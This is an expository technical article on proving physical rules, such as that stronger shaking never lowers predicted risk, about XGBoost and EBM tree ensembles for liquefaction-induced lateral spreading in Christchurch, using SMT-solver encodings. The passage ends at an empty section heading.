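# Proving physical rules about tree ensembles with SMT solvers

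## Tree ensembles, physical rules and why sampled tests leave gaps

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each a short series of yes/no questions about the input. Engineers use such models to predict, for example, where an earthquake will move the ground. The models learn from records rather than mechanics, so ordinary training does not prevent them from contradicting a physical rule, such as that stronger shaking does not make ground movement less likely. A trained ensemble consists only of comparisons and constants, so one can rewrite it exactly as a logical formula. A program called an SMT solver can then either find an input for which the model breaks the rule or prove that none exists.

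A tree ensemble can predict accurately and still contradict physics, which is one reason to prove rules about it. *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) describes a tree ensemble trained with XGBoost on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. The model classified 84.21% of 975 held-out sites correctly, but it had learned part of the relationship between shaking and ground movement backwards. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje examined it with SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the input features and gives each a positive or negative share. At a site with a peak ground acceleration (PGA, a measure of shaking strength) of 0.532 g, PGA had a share of −2.05, which counted heavily against ground movement. At another site, where PGA was only 0.376 g, its share was +1.29, which counted in favour of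 movement.

SHAP values from two different sites do not show what the model would predict if a single site shook harder. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) later used a solver to compare a newly trained model's predictions for the same site under weaker and stronger shaking, and found the same inversion. His study is the running example below.

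### Lateral spreading and the Christchurch data

When an earthquake shakes sand that is loose and saturated with water, the water pressure between the grains rises and the soil can suddenly lose strength and stiffness, a process called liquefaction. If the ground slopes gently, or ends at a free face such as a river bank, the liquefied soil can carry the surface sideways. This movement, called lateral spreading, breaks buried pipes and damages the foundations of bridges and buildings. *On the use of machine learning techniques to predict lateral spreading displacement* (Rathje and Durante, 2020) gives a short account of lateral spreading.

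The Christchurch earthquake of 22 February 2011 killed 185 people and, according to UT Austin's *New Type of Machine Learning Aids Earthquake Risk Prediction*, was among the best documented in history, because the city already had many sensors in place. Durante and Rathje (2021), in *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading*, assembled the dataset on which the later models rest. All of it comes from one earthquake in one geological setting. Kumar's version has 7,291 sites, of which 42% spread. A site counts as having spread if remote sensing showed a horizontal displacement of more than 0.3 m; smaller displacements were statistically indistinguishable from no movement at all. Four features describe each site:

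| Feature | Range in the data | Expected effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater depth | 0.37–6.05 m | less spreading |
| Distance to the nearest free face | 0–3.29 km | less spreading |
| Ground slope | 0–10.92% | more spreading |
| PGA | 0.33–0.57 g | more spreading |

The range of PGA is narrow. Rathje and Durante left it out of their 2020 models because they thought a feature with so little variation could mislead a learning algorithm.

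The 2024 model got the effect of shaking backwards. Hsiao and colleagues traced the fault to the training data, in which 83% of the sites with a PGA above 0.52 g had not spread. The strongly shaken area they mapped was on higher ground and farther from the river, which is enough to explain why it did not spread. Kumar gives a somewhat different explanation, sparse data at low PGA and large distance. For the effect above 0.52 g, Hsiao and colleagues' explanation fits the reported figures better. Strong shaking and safe ground happened to coincide in Christchurch, so the model learned to associate strong shaking with no spreading. The 2024 model was trained on 5,204 of the 6,505 sites in its version of the dataset, and it at least had ground elevation as a fifth feature, which Kumar's models lack.

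### Trees, scores and cells

Each question in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, and the answers lead to a leaf, which holds a constant called the leaf weight. Kumar illustrates this with an ensemble of two small trees. The first splits on groundwater depth at 2.5 m and then on PGA at 0.42 g, and its four leaf weights are 0.3, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.05. The second splits only on distance to the free face, at 1 km, and contributes 0.2 to nearer sites and −0.3 to the rest. Adding the two contributions gives every possible output of the ensemble:

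| Groundwater depth and PGA | Free face nearer than 1 km | Free face at 1 km or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5 m, under 0.42 g | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Under 2.5 m, 0.42 g or more | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 m or more, under 0.42 g | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 2.5 m or more, 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The sum is the score. For an ensemble of $T$ trees,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(\mathbf{x}),$$

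where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of feature values, $h_t(\mathbf{x})$ is the leaf weight that tree $t$ contributes and $\beta_0$ is a constant starting value (zero in the toy example). The logistic function turns a score $s$ into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

A score of 0.25 gives a probability of about 56%, a score of −0.40 about 40%, and a score of zero exactly 50%. The model therefore predicts spreading when the score is positive. This simplifies verification because a rule about the model's prediction becomes a rule about the sign of a sum, with no exponential.

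Gradient boosting produces the trees. Training starts from a constant, then repeatedly fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds it to the sum. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes a version in which the constant is the log-odds of spreading in the training data; calculated over all 7,291 Christchurch sites, it would be about −0.33. A learning rate, 0.01 in that paper, shrinks each tree's contribution so that no single tree dominates.

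Each of the eight entries in the toy table belongs to a cell, a box of the input space on which every tree gives a constant output. Larger ensembles have the same structure. Every split compares one feature with one number, so the thresholds of all the trees together cut the input space into a grid of boxes, and each split gives the same result everywhere within a box. Kumar's main XGBoost model has 100 trees, up to five splits deep, with 2,380 leaves and therefore 2,280 splits in total. Over four features, these splits can produce at most about 10¹¹ boxes. That is too many to inspect by eye, but the number is finite, and the exactness of everything that follows depends on its being finite.

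An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a tree ensemble in which each boosting tree uses only one feature or one pair of features. This restriction makes the model readable, because all the trees for a feature add up to a single step function that an engineer can plot. In an invented example from Hsiao and colleagues' 2026 paper, two features contribute −0.36 and 0.13 and their interaction contributes 0.25, for a score of −0.02 and a probability of 49.5%. Their EBM for Christchurch had the same problem with shaking, and it was visible in the plot. The curve for PGA peaked near 0.46 g and dropped to strongly negative values above 0.51 g.

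One remedy is to add a monotone constraint during training, which forces the score never to fall, or never to rise, as one feature increases. Both XGBoost and EBMs offer this, and constraining PGA this way rules out the inverted effect. But the constraint controls only direction, so a score that falls steadily as groundwater gets deeper can still be above zero at 5 m if a nearby river bank and a steep slope contribute enough. A constraint on a single feature also can't express a rule about distance and shaking together.

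### What a test on sampled points can show

Models are usually tested by measuring their accuracy on sites left out of training. This is a weak check on physical rules, both because test sets are small and because the held-out sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites. In Christchurch, most sites above 0.52 g did not spread, so a model that predicts less spreading under stronger shaking will be right about most of them, in the test as well as in training. That model has the effect of shaking wrong, which would cause wrong predictions at some other place where equally strong shaking hits low, wet ground beside a river.

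Faults are also hard to detect when they affect only rare conditions. The 2026 EBM predicted lower risk where groundwater was very shallow, which again reverses the physical relationship. Only 21 of its roughly 5,100 training sites had groundwater shallower than 0.7 m, and two of those had spread. If such sites are equally rare in the test set, a model could misclassify every one of them and lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

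A more direct test of the rule generates many inputs instead of using the observed sites, runs the model on each, and looks for a violation. A single violation proves that the model breaks the rule. Finding none shows only that the rule holds at the sampled points and in the cells that contain them, and the sample can miss cells narrower than the spacing between points. Kumar tested one rule on a grid of 1.6 billion points and missed a violation that the solver found in a fraction of a second.

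An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be made true. In Kumar's example, two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ must satisfy $x_1 + x_2 > 10$ and $x_1 < 0$. The solver returns *sat*, for satisfiable, with values that work, such as −1 and 12. If the second condition instead requires both numbers to be below 5, no pair works, and the solver returns *unsat*. Trying random pairs could never establish this, however many were tried, but the solver can by deriving it from the inequalities.

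### From a rule to a proof

Checking a physical rule against a tree ensemble takes four steps. Suppose the rule is that the model should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.

1. Write the rule as a formula that must hold for every input in the domain, the bounded box of feature values under study: if groundwater depth exceeds 5 m, the score is at most zero.
2. Negate it. The rule fails exactly when some input has groundwater deeper than 5 m and a score above zero.
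3. Join the negated rule to the encoded model, that is, to the trees written out as nested if-then-else expressions, and to the bounds of the domain.
4. Ask the solver whether the combined formula can be true. If the answer is sat, the values returned are a counterexample, a concrete site description for which the model breaks the rule. If it is unsat, no such input exists and the rule is proved for the whole domain.

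The toy ensemble fails this check. Its table gives a score of 0.10 or 0.25, depending on the shaking, when groundwater is deep and a free face is less than 1 km away. Kumar checked four broadly similar rules on XGBoost models and EBMs, some trained with monotone constraints and some without.

An unsat answer guarantees that the model obeys the rule inside the domain, but not that its predictions match what happens in the ground. In the 2024 Christchurch study, one site moved by 0.388 m although the model gave it only a 15.86% chance of spreading. The dataset listed the distance to the free face as 2,104 m, measured to the Avon River, and ignored a small stream close by. A model that provably obeys a rule about distance will also obey it when the distance is wrong. The labels are open to question too, and a proof about the trees cannot establish whether they are right. Remote sensing marked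 one cluster of sites as spread, but the New Zealand Geotechnical Database, which relied on cracks seen in the ground, recorded minor liquefaction and no apparent sideways movement there.

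## Stating a physical rule as a logical formula

A specification is a physical rule written as a formula that must hold for every input in the domain. To write "deep groundwater prevents lateral spreading" as a specification, one must state how deep the water must be and what the model must predict there. Kumar wrote four specifications, labelled A to D. In the formulas below, $g$ is groundwater depth in metres, $\ell$ is distance to the nearest free face in kilometres, $s$ is slope in per cent, $p$ is PGA in units of gravitational acceleration, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the score of a site with features $\mathbf{x} = (g,\ell,s,p)$. The arrow means "if … then" and $\land$ means "and".

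| Rule | In words | Formula, for all inputs in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model does not predict spreading | $g > 5 \Rightarrow f(\mathbf{x}) \le 0$ |
| B | The score never falls as PGA rises | $p' \ge p \Rightarrow f(g,\ell,s,p') \ge f(g,\ell,s,p)$ |
| C | Farther than 2.5 km from a free face, with PGA below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading | $(\ell > 2.5 \land p < 0.35) \Rightarrow f(\mathbf{x}) \le 0$ |
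| D | The same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1% | $(\ell > 2.5 \land p < 0.35 \land s < 0.1) \Rightarrow f(\mathbf{x}) \le 0$ |

The premise, before the arrow, defines the region where the rule applies. Rule A is a single-feature threshold, with one condition in its premise and a fixed limit on the score. Rule B compares two inputs that differ only in their PGA values, $p$ and $p'$. It puts no limit on the score, so even a model that predicts spreading everywhere can satisfy it. Rules C and D are compound conditions, in which several features must meet their thresholds at once.

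The toy ensemble of two trees fails rule A but satisfies the other three rules. Its score rises in every row and column of the table as PGA passes 0.42 g, for example from 0.10 to 0.25, so rule B holds. A site more than 2.5 km from a free face with a PGA below 0.35 g can score only 0.00 or −0.40. Neither score is above zero, so rules C and D also hold.

Rules A, C and D can use a limit other than zero. With a limit of zero, a site with groundwater at 5.5 m may still get a 49% probability of spreading. An engineer who finds that too lenient can require a probability of at most $q$ by writing $f \le \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which gives a limit of about −2.20 for 10%. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) checks a compound rule of this kind on a model of football matches and proves that no pair of midfield passes that includes a backward pass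 leads to a predicted chance of scoring above 10%.

### Where the thresholds come from

Rule A is based on the physical trend that deeper groundwater leaves a smaller thickness of saturated soil that can liquefy. The 5 m threshold is a convention. Kumar cites work by Geyin and colleagues in which surface signs of liquefaction became negligible once groundwater was deeper than 3–4 m, and he chose a higher threshold to be cautious. Raising the threshold shrinks the region where the rule applies, which makes the rule weaker and easier to defend.

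Rule B has no threshold. Kumar derives it from soil dynamics and takes it to hold whatever the values of the other features.

Both thresholds in rule C come from the Christchurch records. Kumar chose 2.5 km because it is beyond the farthest documented spreading in the city, and 0.35 g because the lowest PGA with confirmed spreading was 0.37 g. A PGA of 0.35 g is weak shaking only compared with the rest of this dataset, which starts at about 0.33 g.

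The distance threshold looks very lenient. *Changes in Vulnerability to Lateral Spreading*, an appendix to a land-damage assessment by New Zealand's public disaster insurer, the Natural Hazards Commission, reports that spreading in the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010–2011 reached up to 400 m from a free face. In the 2026 EBM of Hsiao and colleagues, the contribution of distance to the score was already negative at 0.49 km. But the recorded distance can be wrong. The 2024 dataset listed the site beside a small stream as 2,104 m from the river, and that site spread at a PGA of 0.367 g. If Kumar had set his thresholds at 2 km and 0.37 g, the site would have met the rule's premise, and a model that correctly predicted spreading there would have broken the rule.

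Rule D has a firmer physical basis than rule C because it excludes both the free face and the slope. The Natural Hazards Commission reports that lateral spreading in Christchurch mostly affected flat land close to a river, so a rule that flat ground does not spread would be false. Rule C excludes only the free face and allows any slope up to the edge of the domain, although much of the land that moved a long way in Christchurch sloped at only 1–2%.

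Kumar presents the four rules as test cases for the method. He describes the thresholds in A and C as bounds for Christchurch that engineers elsewhere would have to recalibrate.

### The input domain

Kumar checks all four rules over the same box, called $\mathcal{X}$ in the formulas below:

$$0.37 \le g \le 6.05, \quad 0 \le \ell \le 3.29, \quad 0 \le s \le 10.5, \quad 0.33 \le p \le 0.57.$$

These bounds are rounded from the ranges in the data. They exclude two outliers, one with a slope of 10.9% and one with a PGA of 0.329 g, and contain the other 7,289 sites.

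Bounds are necessary because a decision tree returns a leaf weight for any number, including a groundwater depth of −3 m or a PGA of 40 g. Without bounds, the solver could return such an input as a counterexample. Bounds also limit what a proof covers. A site with a PGA of 0.2 g lies outside Kumar's domain, and he treats the model's behaviour there as extrapolation. A tree ensemble's score stays constant as a feature moves further outside its training range, because the thresholds in the trees lie between values seen in training. Changing the PGA from 0.1 g to 0.2 g therefore never changes the score.

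The bounds also determine how much of the domain each premise covers. Rule A applies to about 18% of the domain by volume, rule C to 2% and rule D to about 0.02%. Only four training sites meet the premise of C and only one meets that of D, and none of them spread. The data are therefore of little use for checking whether the model behaves correctly in these two regions, which is a reason to state rules for them.

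A box treats the features as independent, so it can contain combinations that never occur in nature. Devos and colleagues let the user add constraints that relate features to each other, for example that a football player cannot take a penalty with his hands. They warn that without these constraints, a solver can reach very large outputs by combining tree paths that are logically compatible but impossible in practice. Kumar adds no such constraints.

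### Negating the rule

A rule of the form "for all inputs, $P$" fails exactly when some input satisfies "not $P$". Here $P$ is itself an "if … then" statement, with a premise $R$ and a conclusion $Q$, and such a statement fails only where the premise holds and the conclusion does not:

$$\neg\big(\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}: R(\mathbf{x}) \Rightarrow Q(\mathbf{x})\big) \;\equiv\; \exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}: R(\mathbf{x}) \land \neg Q(\mathbf{x}).$$

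The symbol $\forall$ means "for all", $\exists$ means "there exists" and $\neg$ means "not". For rule C, the negation is

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}: \ell > 2.5 \;\land\; p < 0.35 \;\land\; f(\mathbf{x}) > 0.$$

The premise stays the same and only the conclusion changes. Writing "if $\ell > 2.5$ and $p < 0.35$, then $f > 0$" instead would give a useless answer, because any site close to a river makes that statement true. The solver would therefore return sat whether or not the model obeys rule C.

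The negation also removes the words "for all", which would require a claim about infinitely many inputs, and leaves a search for four numbers. Rule B needs five because its negation contains two values of PGA. That negation also includes the model twice, so checking it takes more computation.

### How the rules depend on one another

Every input that meets the premise of D also meets the premise of C, and the two rules have the same conclusion. Rule C therefore implies rule D, so any counterexample to D is also a counterexample to C. D does not imply C, because a model might break C only on steeper ground. Kumar includes D to find out whether a violation of C persists on flat ground. The counterexample to C that he reports for his unconstrained XGBoost model has a slope of 0.05%, so it also shows that the model breaks D.

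The same reasoning applies to thresholds. Kumar repeated the check of rule A on this model with seven different groundwater depths, and the model broke the rule each time:

| Groundwater threshold (m) | Score of the counterexample |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | +0.131 |
| 3.5 | +1.405 |
| 4.0 | +0.062 |
| 4.5 | +0.366 |
| 5.0 | +1.405 |
| 5.5 | +1.405 |
| 6.0 | +0.045 |

A site with groundwater deeper than 6 m also has groundwater deeper than 3 m, so the counterexample in the last row refutes all seven versions of the rule. A single bad cell between 6.00 and 6.05 m would therefore be enough to produce all seven violations, although Kumar takes the table as evidence of a persistent pattern rather than a narrow edge case. Checking separate bands, such as 3 to 3.5 m and 3.5 to 4 m, would show how widespread the violations are.

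The scores also don't measure how badly the model breaks each version of the rule, because the solver returns any input that satisfies the formula, not necessarily the worst one. For the 4 m threshold, it returned an input with a score of 0.062, although the input it found for 5.5 m, with a score of 1.405, breaks the 4 m version too. Elsewhere in the study, Kumar reports counterexamples to the 5 m rule with scores of 0.065 and 2.31.

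Monotonicity can simplify the other rules. If a model satisfies rule B, its highest scores under the premise of C occur just below 0.35 g, so lower values of PGA need no separate check. If the score moves in the expected direction for all four features, rule A needs to be checked at only one extreme site, with groundwater just over 5 m deep, a free face at distance zero, a slope of 10.5% and a PGA of 0.57 g. If the model does not predict spreading there, it does not predict spreading anywhere that rule A applies.

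### When a formula is misleading

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If no input in the domain satisfies the "if" part of a rule, every model satisfies the rule and the solver returns unsat. This would happen with rule A if its threshold were 6.1 m, because the domain ends at 6.05 m. It would also happen with rule C if someone entered the distance in metres and wrote $\ell > 2500$.

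This mistake is easy to miss because a proof comes with no example to inspect. If a premise is too broad, by contrast, the solver is likely to return a counterexample that an engineer can recognise as a reasonable prediction. A second query containing only the premise and the bounds of the domain can check for an empty premise, and it should return sat. Kumar's premises are not empty, because even his coarsest test grid had 18,900 points that satisfied C's premise and 630 that satisfied D's.

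The choice between strict and non-strict inequalities can also change the answer. The toy ensemble gives a score of exactly zero to some sites that meet the premise of rule C, so it satisfies the rule with $f \le 0$ and breaks it with $f < 0$. Kumar's version is right for his models, which predict spreading only when the score is above zero. Rule B needs a non-strict conclusion. The score is constant within a cell, so no tree ensemble can satisfy a rule that the score always rises with PGA. Devos and colleagues describe monotonicity in words as an increase in the output, but in their formula they search for a decrease, which correctly tests that the score never falls.

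A formula can express a rule exactly even when the rule is wrong for the data. Rule B is sound mechanics for a single site that shakes harder while everything else stays the same, but the formula holds only groundwater depth, distance and slope fixed. In the training data for the 2026 EBM, 35 sites had groundwater shallower than 1.2 m and a PGA above 0.51 g, and only two of them spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the features, such as soil type, explains this. If they are right, low scores are accurate for these sites, and a model may have to predict some of them wrongly to obey rule B.

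Correct rules do not guarantee a good model. A model that gives every site a score of −1 satisfies all four of Kumar's rules but never predicts spreading. It would still be correct for 58% of the Christchurch sites. Rules A, C and D only forbid predictions of spreading, and none of the four requires one.

A rule that the model must predict spreading on strongly shaken ground beside a river would be harder to justify. Spreading needs several conditions at once, so one missing condition can rule it out, but the four features are not enough to establish that all the conditions are present. One site that Hsiao and colleagues examined was only 0.09 km from the river and had a PGA of 0.52 g, yet it did not spread.

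### Rules for a predicted displacement

Some models predict how far the ground will move instead of whether it will spread. If the output $d(\mathbf{x})$ is a displacement in metres, rule A could become

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}: \quad g > 5 \;\Rightarrow\; d(\mathbf{x}) \le 0.3.$$

The limit of 0.3 m is a natural choice because it is the threshold for counting a Christchurch site as having spread. For a model trained on the logarithm of displacement, the limit becomes $\ln 0.3$, or about −1.20. Rule B keeps the same form, with $d$ in place of $f$.

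A more basic rule requires every output to be physically possible. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, call this plausibility of range. For displacement, it could read

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}: \quad 0 \le d(\mathbf{x}) \le d_{\max},$$

where the engineer chooses $d_{\max}$. The rule fails if some input gives $d(\mathbf{x}) < 0$ or $d(\mathbf{x}) > d_{\max}$. The lower bound is worth checking, since a sum of leaf weights can be negative even if every displacement in the training data was positive. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani caution that such a property is generally not enough to ensure safety.

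UT Austin reports that Durante and Rathje predicted displacement in classes, from none to more than 1 m. A boosted classifier typically computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Rule A would then require the score for "none" to be at least as high as every other score wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m.

An engineer might also want the model to stay close to an established formula. The Natural Hazards Commission describes one by Zhang and colleagues in which displacement is proportional to $(L/H)^{-0.8}$, where $L$ is the distance to the free face and $H$ is the height of that face. A rule containing this power can't be expressed in linear arithmetic. It might also be a poor rule for Christchurch, where formulas of this type have given mixed results. Two studies found that another widely used formula, by Youd and colleagues, greatly overestimated the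 measured movement, while a third study, at different river sections, found that it greatly underestimated the movement.

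## Translating a trained ensemble into a formula

Each negated rule contains the score $f(\mathbf{x})$, so the formula must include the trees. There are several equivalent ways to write the same ensemble, which differ in the variables and constraints the solver has to handle. The toy ensemble of two trees is small enough to write out in full. With rule A as the example, the solver must determine whether the domain contains a site with groundwater deeper than 5 m and a score above zero.

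### Nested if-then-else terms

Kumar turns each tree into a nested expression, in which $\text{If}(c, a, b)$ equals $a$ where condition $c$ holds and $b$ everywhere else. In the larger toy tree, the splits on PGA form two inner expressions, one for shallow and one for deep groundwater:

$$h_{\text{shallow}}=\text{If}(p<0.42,\ 0.3,\ 0.5),$$

$$h_{\text{deep}}=\text{If}(p<0.42,\ -0.1,\ 0.05).$$

Placing them inside the split on groundwater depth gives the whole tree, and the smaller tree needs only one condition:

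$$h_1=\text{If}(g<2.5,\ h_{\text{shallow}},\ h_{\text{deep}}),$$

$$h_2 = \text{If}(\ell<1,\ 0.2,\ -0.3).$$

A short recursive program produces these expressions. XGBoost can export a model as a JSON text file that gives the feature, threshold and two children of every split, and the weight of every leaf. Starting at the root of a tree, the program does the following at each node:

1. If the node is a leaf, it returns the leaf weight as a constant.
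2. If the node is a split on feature $x_j$ at threshold $\theta$, it runs itself on both children and returns $\text{If}(x_j<\theta,\ \text{yes-child},\ \text{no-child})$.

The score is the sum of the resulting expressions plus the constant $\beta_0$, which XGBoost calls the base score and which is zero in the toy example. The full query for rule A is then

$$\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X} \;\land\; g>5 \;\land\; h_1+h_2>0.$$

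A site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face at 0.5 km and a PGA of 0.45 g satisfies it, with a score of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

The formula grows with the number of leaves, not the number of cells, because it adds the trees' outputs instead of listing the total for each cell. A hundred trees of depth 5 can have at most 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 leaves, and Kumar's main model has 2,380. Listing that model's cells could take up to 10¹¹ entries.

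### One conjunction per leaf

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, describe VeriGB, a tool that checks whether a small change to an input can alter a boosted model's prediction. Its encoding gives each tree a real variable for its output, here $w_1$ and $w_2$. Every leaf becomes a conjunction of the conditions on the path to it and a statement of its weight, and "or" (written $\lor$) joins the leaves of a tree:

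$$\begin{aligned}
&(g<2.5 \land p<0.42 \land w_1=0.3)\ \lor\ (g<2.5 \land p\ge 0.42 \land w_1=0.5)\\
\lor\ &(g\ge 2.5 \land p<0.42 \land w_1=-0.1)\ \lor\ (g\ge 2.5 \land p\ge 0.42 \land w_1=0.05).
\end{aligned}$$

The other tree gives $(\ell<1 \land w_2=0.2) \lor (\ell\ge 1 \land w_2=-0.3)$. A final equation, $\mathit{out}=w_1+w_2$, defines the score.

Only one leaf of a tree can be true at a time, because the paths to any two leaves separate at some split, where one path requires the condition and the other requires its negation. Einziger and colleagues use this to prove that whenever the formula is true, $\mathit{out}$ equals the model's output, so a counterexample is genuine. An unsat answer also requires that every input make the formula true for some value of $\mathit{out}$, since a proof would not cover an input that could not. This requirement is met because a tree sends every input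 to some leaf.

The flat list of leaves repeats the conditions near the root many times. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves with five conditions each, for a total of 160. Devos and colleagues use a more compact encoding that follows the shape of the tree. At each split, either the condition and the encoding of the left branch are both true, or the negated condition and the encoding of the right branch are. Each of the 31 splits appears twice, so the formula contains 62 conditions.

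A model with several classes, such as ranges of displacement, has one sum of trees per class. For $c$ classes with outputs $\mathit{out}_1,\dots,\mathit{out}_c$, a variable $\mathit{arg}$ can hold the predicted class:

$$\bigvee_{j=1}^{c}\Big(\mathit{arg}=j\ \land\ \bigwedge_{k\neq j}\mathit{out}_j>\mathit{out}_k\Big).$$

The formula printed in the VeriGB paper needs two corrections to reach this form. First, it requires each class's score to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Second, it uses "or" to join statements of the form "$\mathit{arg}=j$ if and only if class $j$ scores highest", and with three or more classes a wrong value of $\mathit{arg}$ can satisfy the joined statement. Even in the corrected version, an input for which two classes share the highest score satisfies none of the alternatives, so a proof would not cover it. Einziger and colleagues assume that every input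 has a single class and suggest breaking ties by class number.

Rule A for displacement classes can be checked without $\mathit{arg}$. The rule fails if groundwater is deeper than 5 m and some class scores higher than "none", so the solver can check each of the other classes in a separate query, and these queries can run in parallel. The rule holds if every query returns unsat. VeriGB splits its robustness queries by class in the same way.

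Einziger and colleagues also shrink the formula by removing leaves that the query makes unreachable. Rule A requires $g>5$, which contradicts $g<2.5$, so two of the four leaves in the larger toy tree disappear:

$$(p<0.42 \land w_1=-0.1)\ \lor\ (p\ge 0.42 \land w_1=0.05).$$

This pruning is safe because a leaf that contradicts the query could never be part of a solution. Einziger and colleagues prove that, when joined to the query, the pruned model has a solution exactly when the original does. Finding these leaves doesn't require a solver, because each split tests a single feature and its threshold can be compared directly with the query's bounds. Devos and colleagues prune whole branches instead of single leaves. For a question about people aged 32 or older, they can remove everything on the younger side of a split at age 23.

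How much pruning helps depends on the query. VeriGB checks a small box around one input, and most leaves don't overlap that box, so they can be pruned. Rule A restricts only groundwater depth, so every leaf whose path doesn't test depth has to stay. Rules C and D restrict more features, so more leaves can be removed. A pruned formula is valid only for the query it was built for, so each rule needs its own formula.

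### One 0/1 variable per threshold

The exact depth of the groundwater does not matter to a tree, only which thresholds it exceeds. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, exploit this by replacing every real feature with 0/1 variables, one per threshold. They developed the encoding to find out whether changing chosen features alone can flip a prediction, but it also works for rule A. The toy query needs four such variables, three for the trees and one for the 5 m limit in the rule:

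| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| $u_1$ | $g<2.5$ |
| $u_2$ | $g\le 5$ |
| $v$ | $p<0.42$ |
| $z$ | $\ell<1$ |

Without further constraints, the solver treats these variables as independent and could set $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0$, which describes groundwater that is both shallower than 2.5 m and deeper than 5 m. The ordering constraint $u_1\Rightarrow u_2$ excludes this. In general, a feature with $k$ thresholds has $k$ variables and $2^k$ possible settings. The ordering constraints leave $k+1$ of these, one for each segment of the feature's range.

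Every node of a tree also gets a variable that equals 1 if the input visits the node. The root's variable is always 1. If the input visits a split and the condition holds, it must visit the yes-child, and otherwise the no-child. In the larger toy tree, let $r$ stand for the node that an input reaches when $g\ge 2.5$, and $t_3$ and $t_4$ for the two leaves below it. The constraints on that side are

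$$\neg u_1\Rightarrow r,\qquad r\land v\Rightarrow t_3,\qquad r\land\neg v\Rightarrow t_4.$$

With $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the other leaves of this tree, and $t_5$ and $t_6$ for the leaves of the smaller tree, the condition that the score is above zero becomes a single inequality. Multiplying all the weights by 100 makes them whole numbers:

$$30t_1+50t_2-10t_3+5t_4+20t_5-30t_6\ \ge\ 1.$$

This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a linear inequality over variables that take only the values 0 and 1. The premise of rule A sets $u_2=0$, which forces $u_1=0$ and $r=1$. Choosing $v=0$ and $z=1$ then gives $t_4=t_5=1$ and a total of 25. Any site in the matching box, including the one above, is a counterexample.

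One more constraint requires exactly one leaf per tree to have the value 1. Without it, the solver could report a false counterexample, though Ahmad and colleagues call it an optional aid to the solver. The implications only force a visited node's child to be 1, so the solver could also set leaves that the input never reaches to 1 and add their weights. An unsat answer would still be correct without the constraint, since leaving it out can only add solutions.

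Ahmad and colleagues compare the problem to packing a knapsack, where arithmetic matters only in the final sum, and argue that a general SMT encoding hides this structure from the solver. In their encoding, however, the variables no longer carry feature values. A rule that relates two features, such as "distance in metres is more than a hundred times groundwater depth", needs those values, which the other two encodings keep. All four of Kumar's rules compare single features with constants or with themselves, so they can be written in any of the three encodings.

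### Lookup tables in an EBM

An explainable boosting machine stores its step functions as tables, so Kumar encodes the tables and not the trees that produced them. A single-feature function becomes a chain of conditions. Suppose an EBM has boundaries for distance at 0.5, 1 and 2 km, with contributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 in the four bins. The two middle bins have equal contributions and can merge, which gives

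$$f_\ell(\ell)=\text{If}\big(\ell<0.5,\ 0.4,\ \text{If}(\ell<2,\ 0.1,\ -0.3)\big).$$

A function of two features becomes a set of conditions on one feature nested inside conditions on the other. The score is the sum of the intercept and all the functions.

| Model | Part | Size of the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 100 trees of depth 5 | all trees | 2,380 leaves |
| EBM | four single-feature functions | about 2,900 if-then-else nodes |
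| EBM | six pairwise functions | about 23,400 if-then-else nodes |

The single-feature part had 4,043 bins before merging reduced the number. The pairwise part is much larger because a table with $m$ bins for one feature and $n$ for the other has $mn$ entries. In total, the EBM needs more than ten times as many conditions as the XGBoost model has splits (2,280), although the EBM is easier for a person to read.

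### Probability limits without the exponential

An engineer can replace a probability limit $q$ in a rule with the score limit $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, as in the 10% version of rule A. The replacement is exact because the logistic function is strictly increasing, so the probability exceeds $q$ exactly when the score exceeds the score limit. It also removes the exponential from the formula, since linear real arithmetic cannot express it. The score limit is usually irrational, so the engineer must round it in the direction that makes the rule stricter. For 10% the limit is −2.19722…, and proving that the score never exceeds −2.1973 is enough to show that the probability never exceeds 10%.

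Ahmad and colleagues use the same step for a query with two limits. They look for a pair of inputs, one with a predicted probability of at least $0.5+\pi$ and the other with at most $0.5-\pi$, where the user chooses the gap $\pi$. The corresponding score limits are $\delta$ and $-\delta$, with $\delta=\ln\frac{0.5+\pi}{0.5-\pi}$. Their experiments use $\pi=0.15$, which gives $\delta\approx 0.619$.

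### Where the formula can differ from the model

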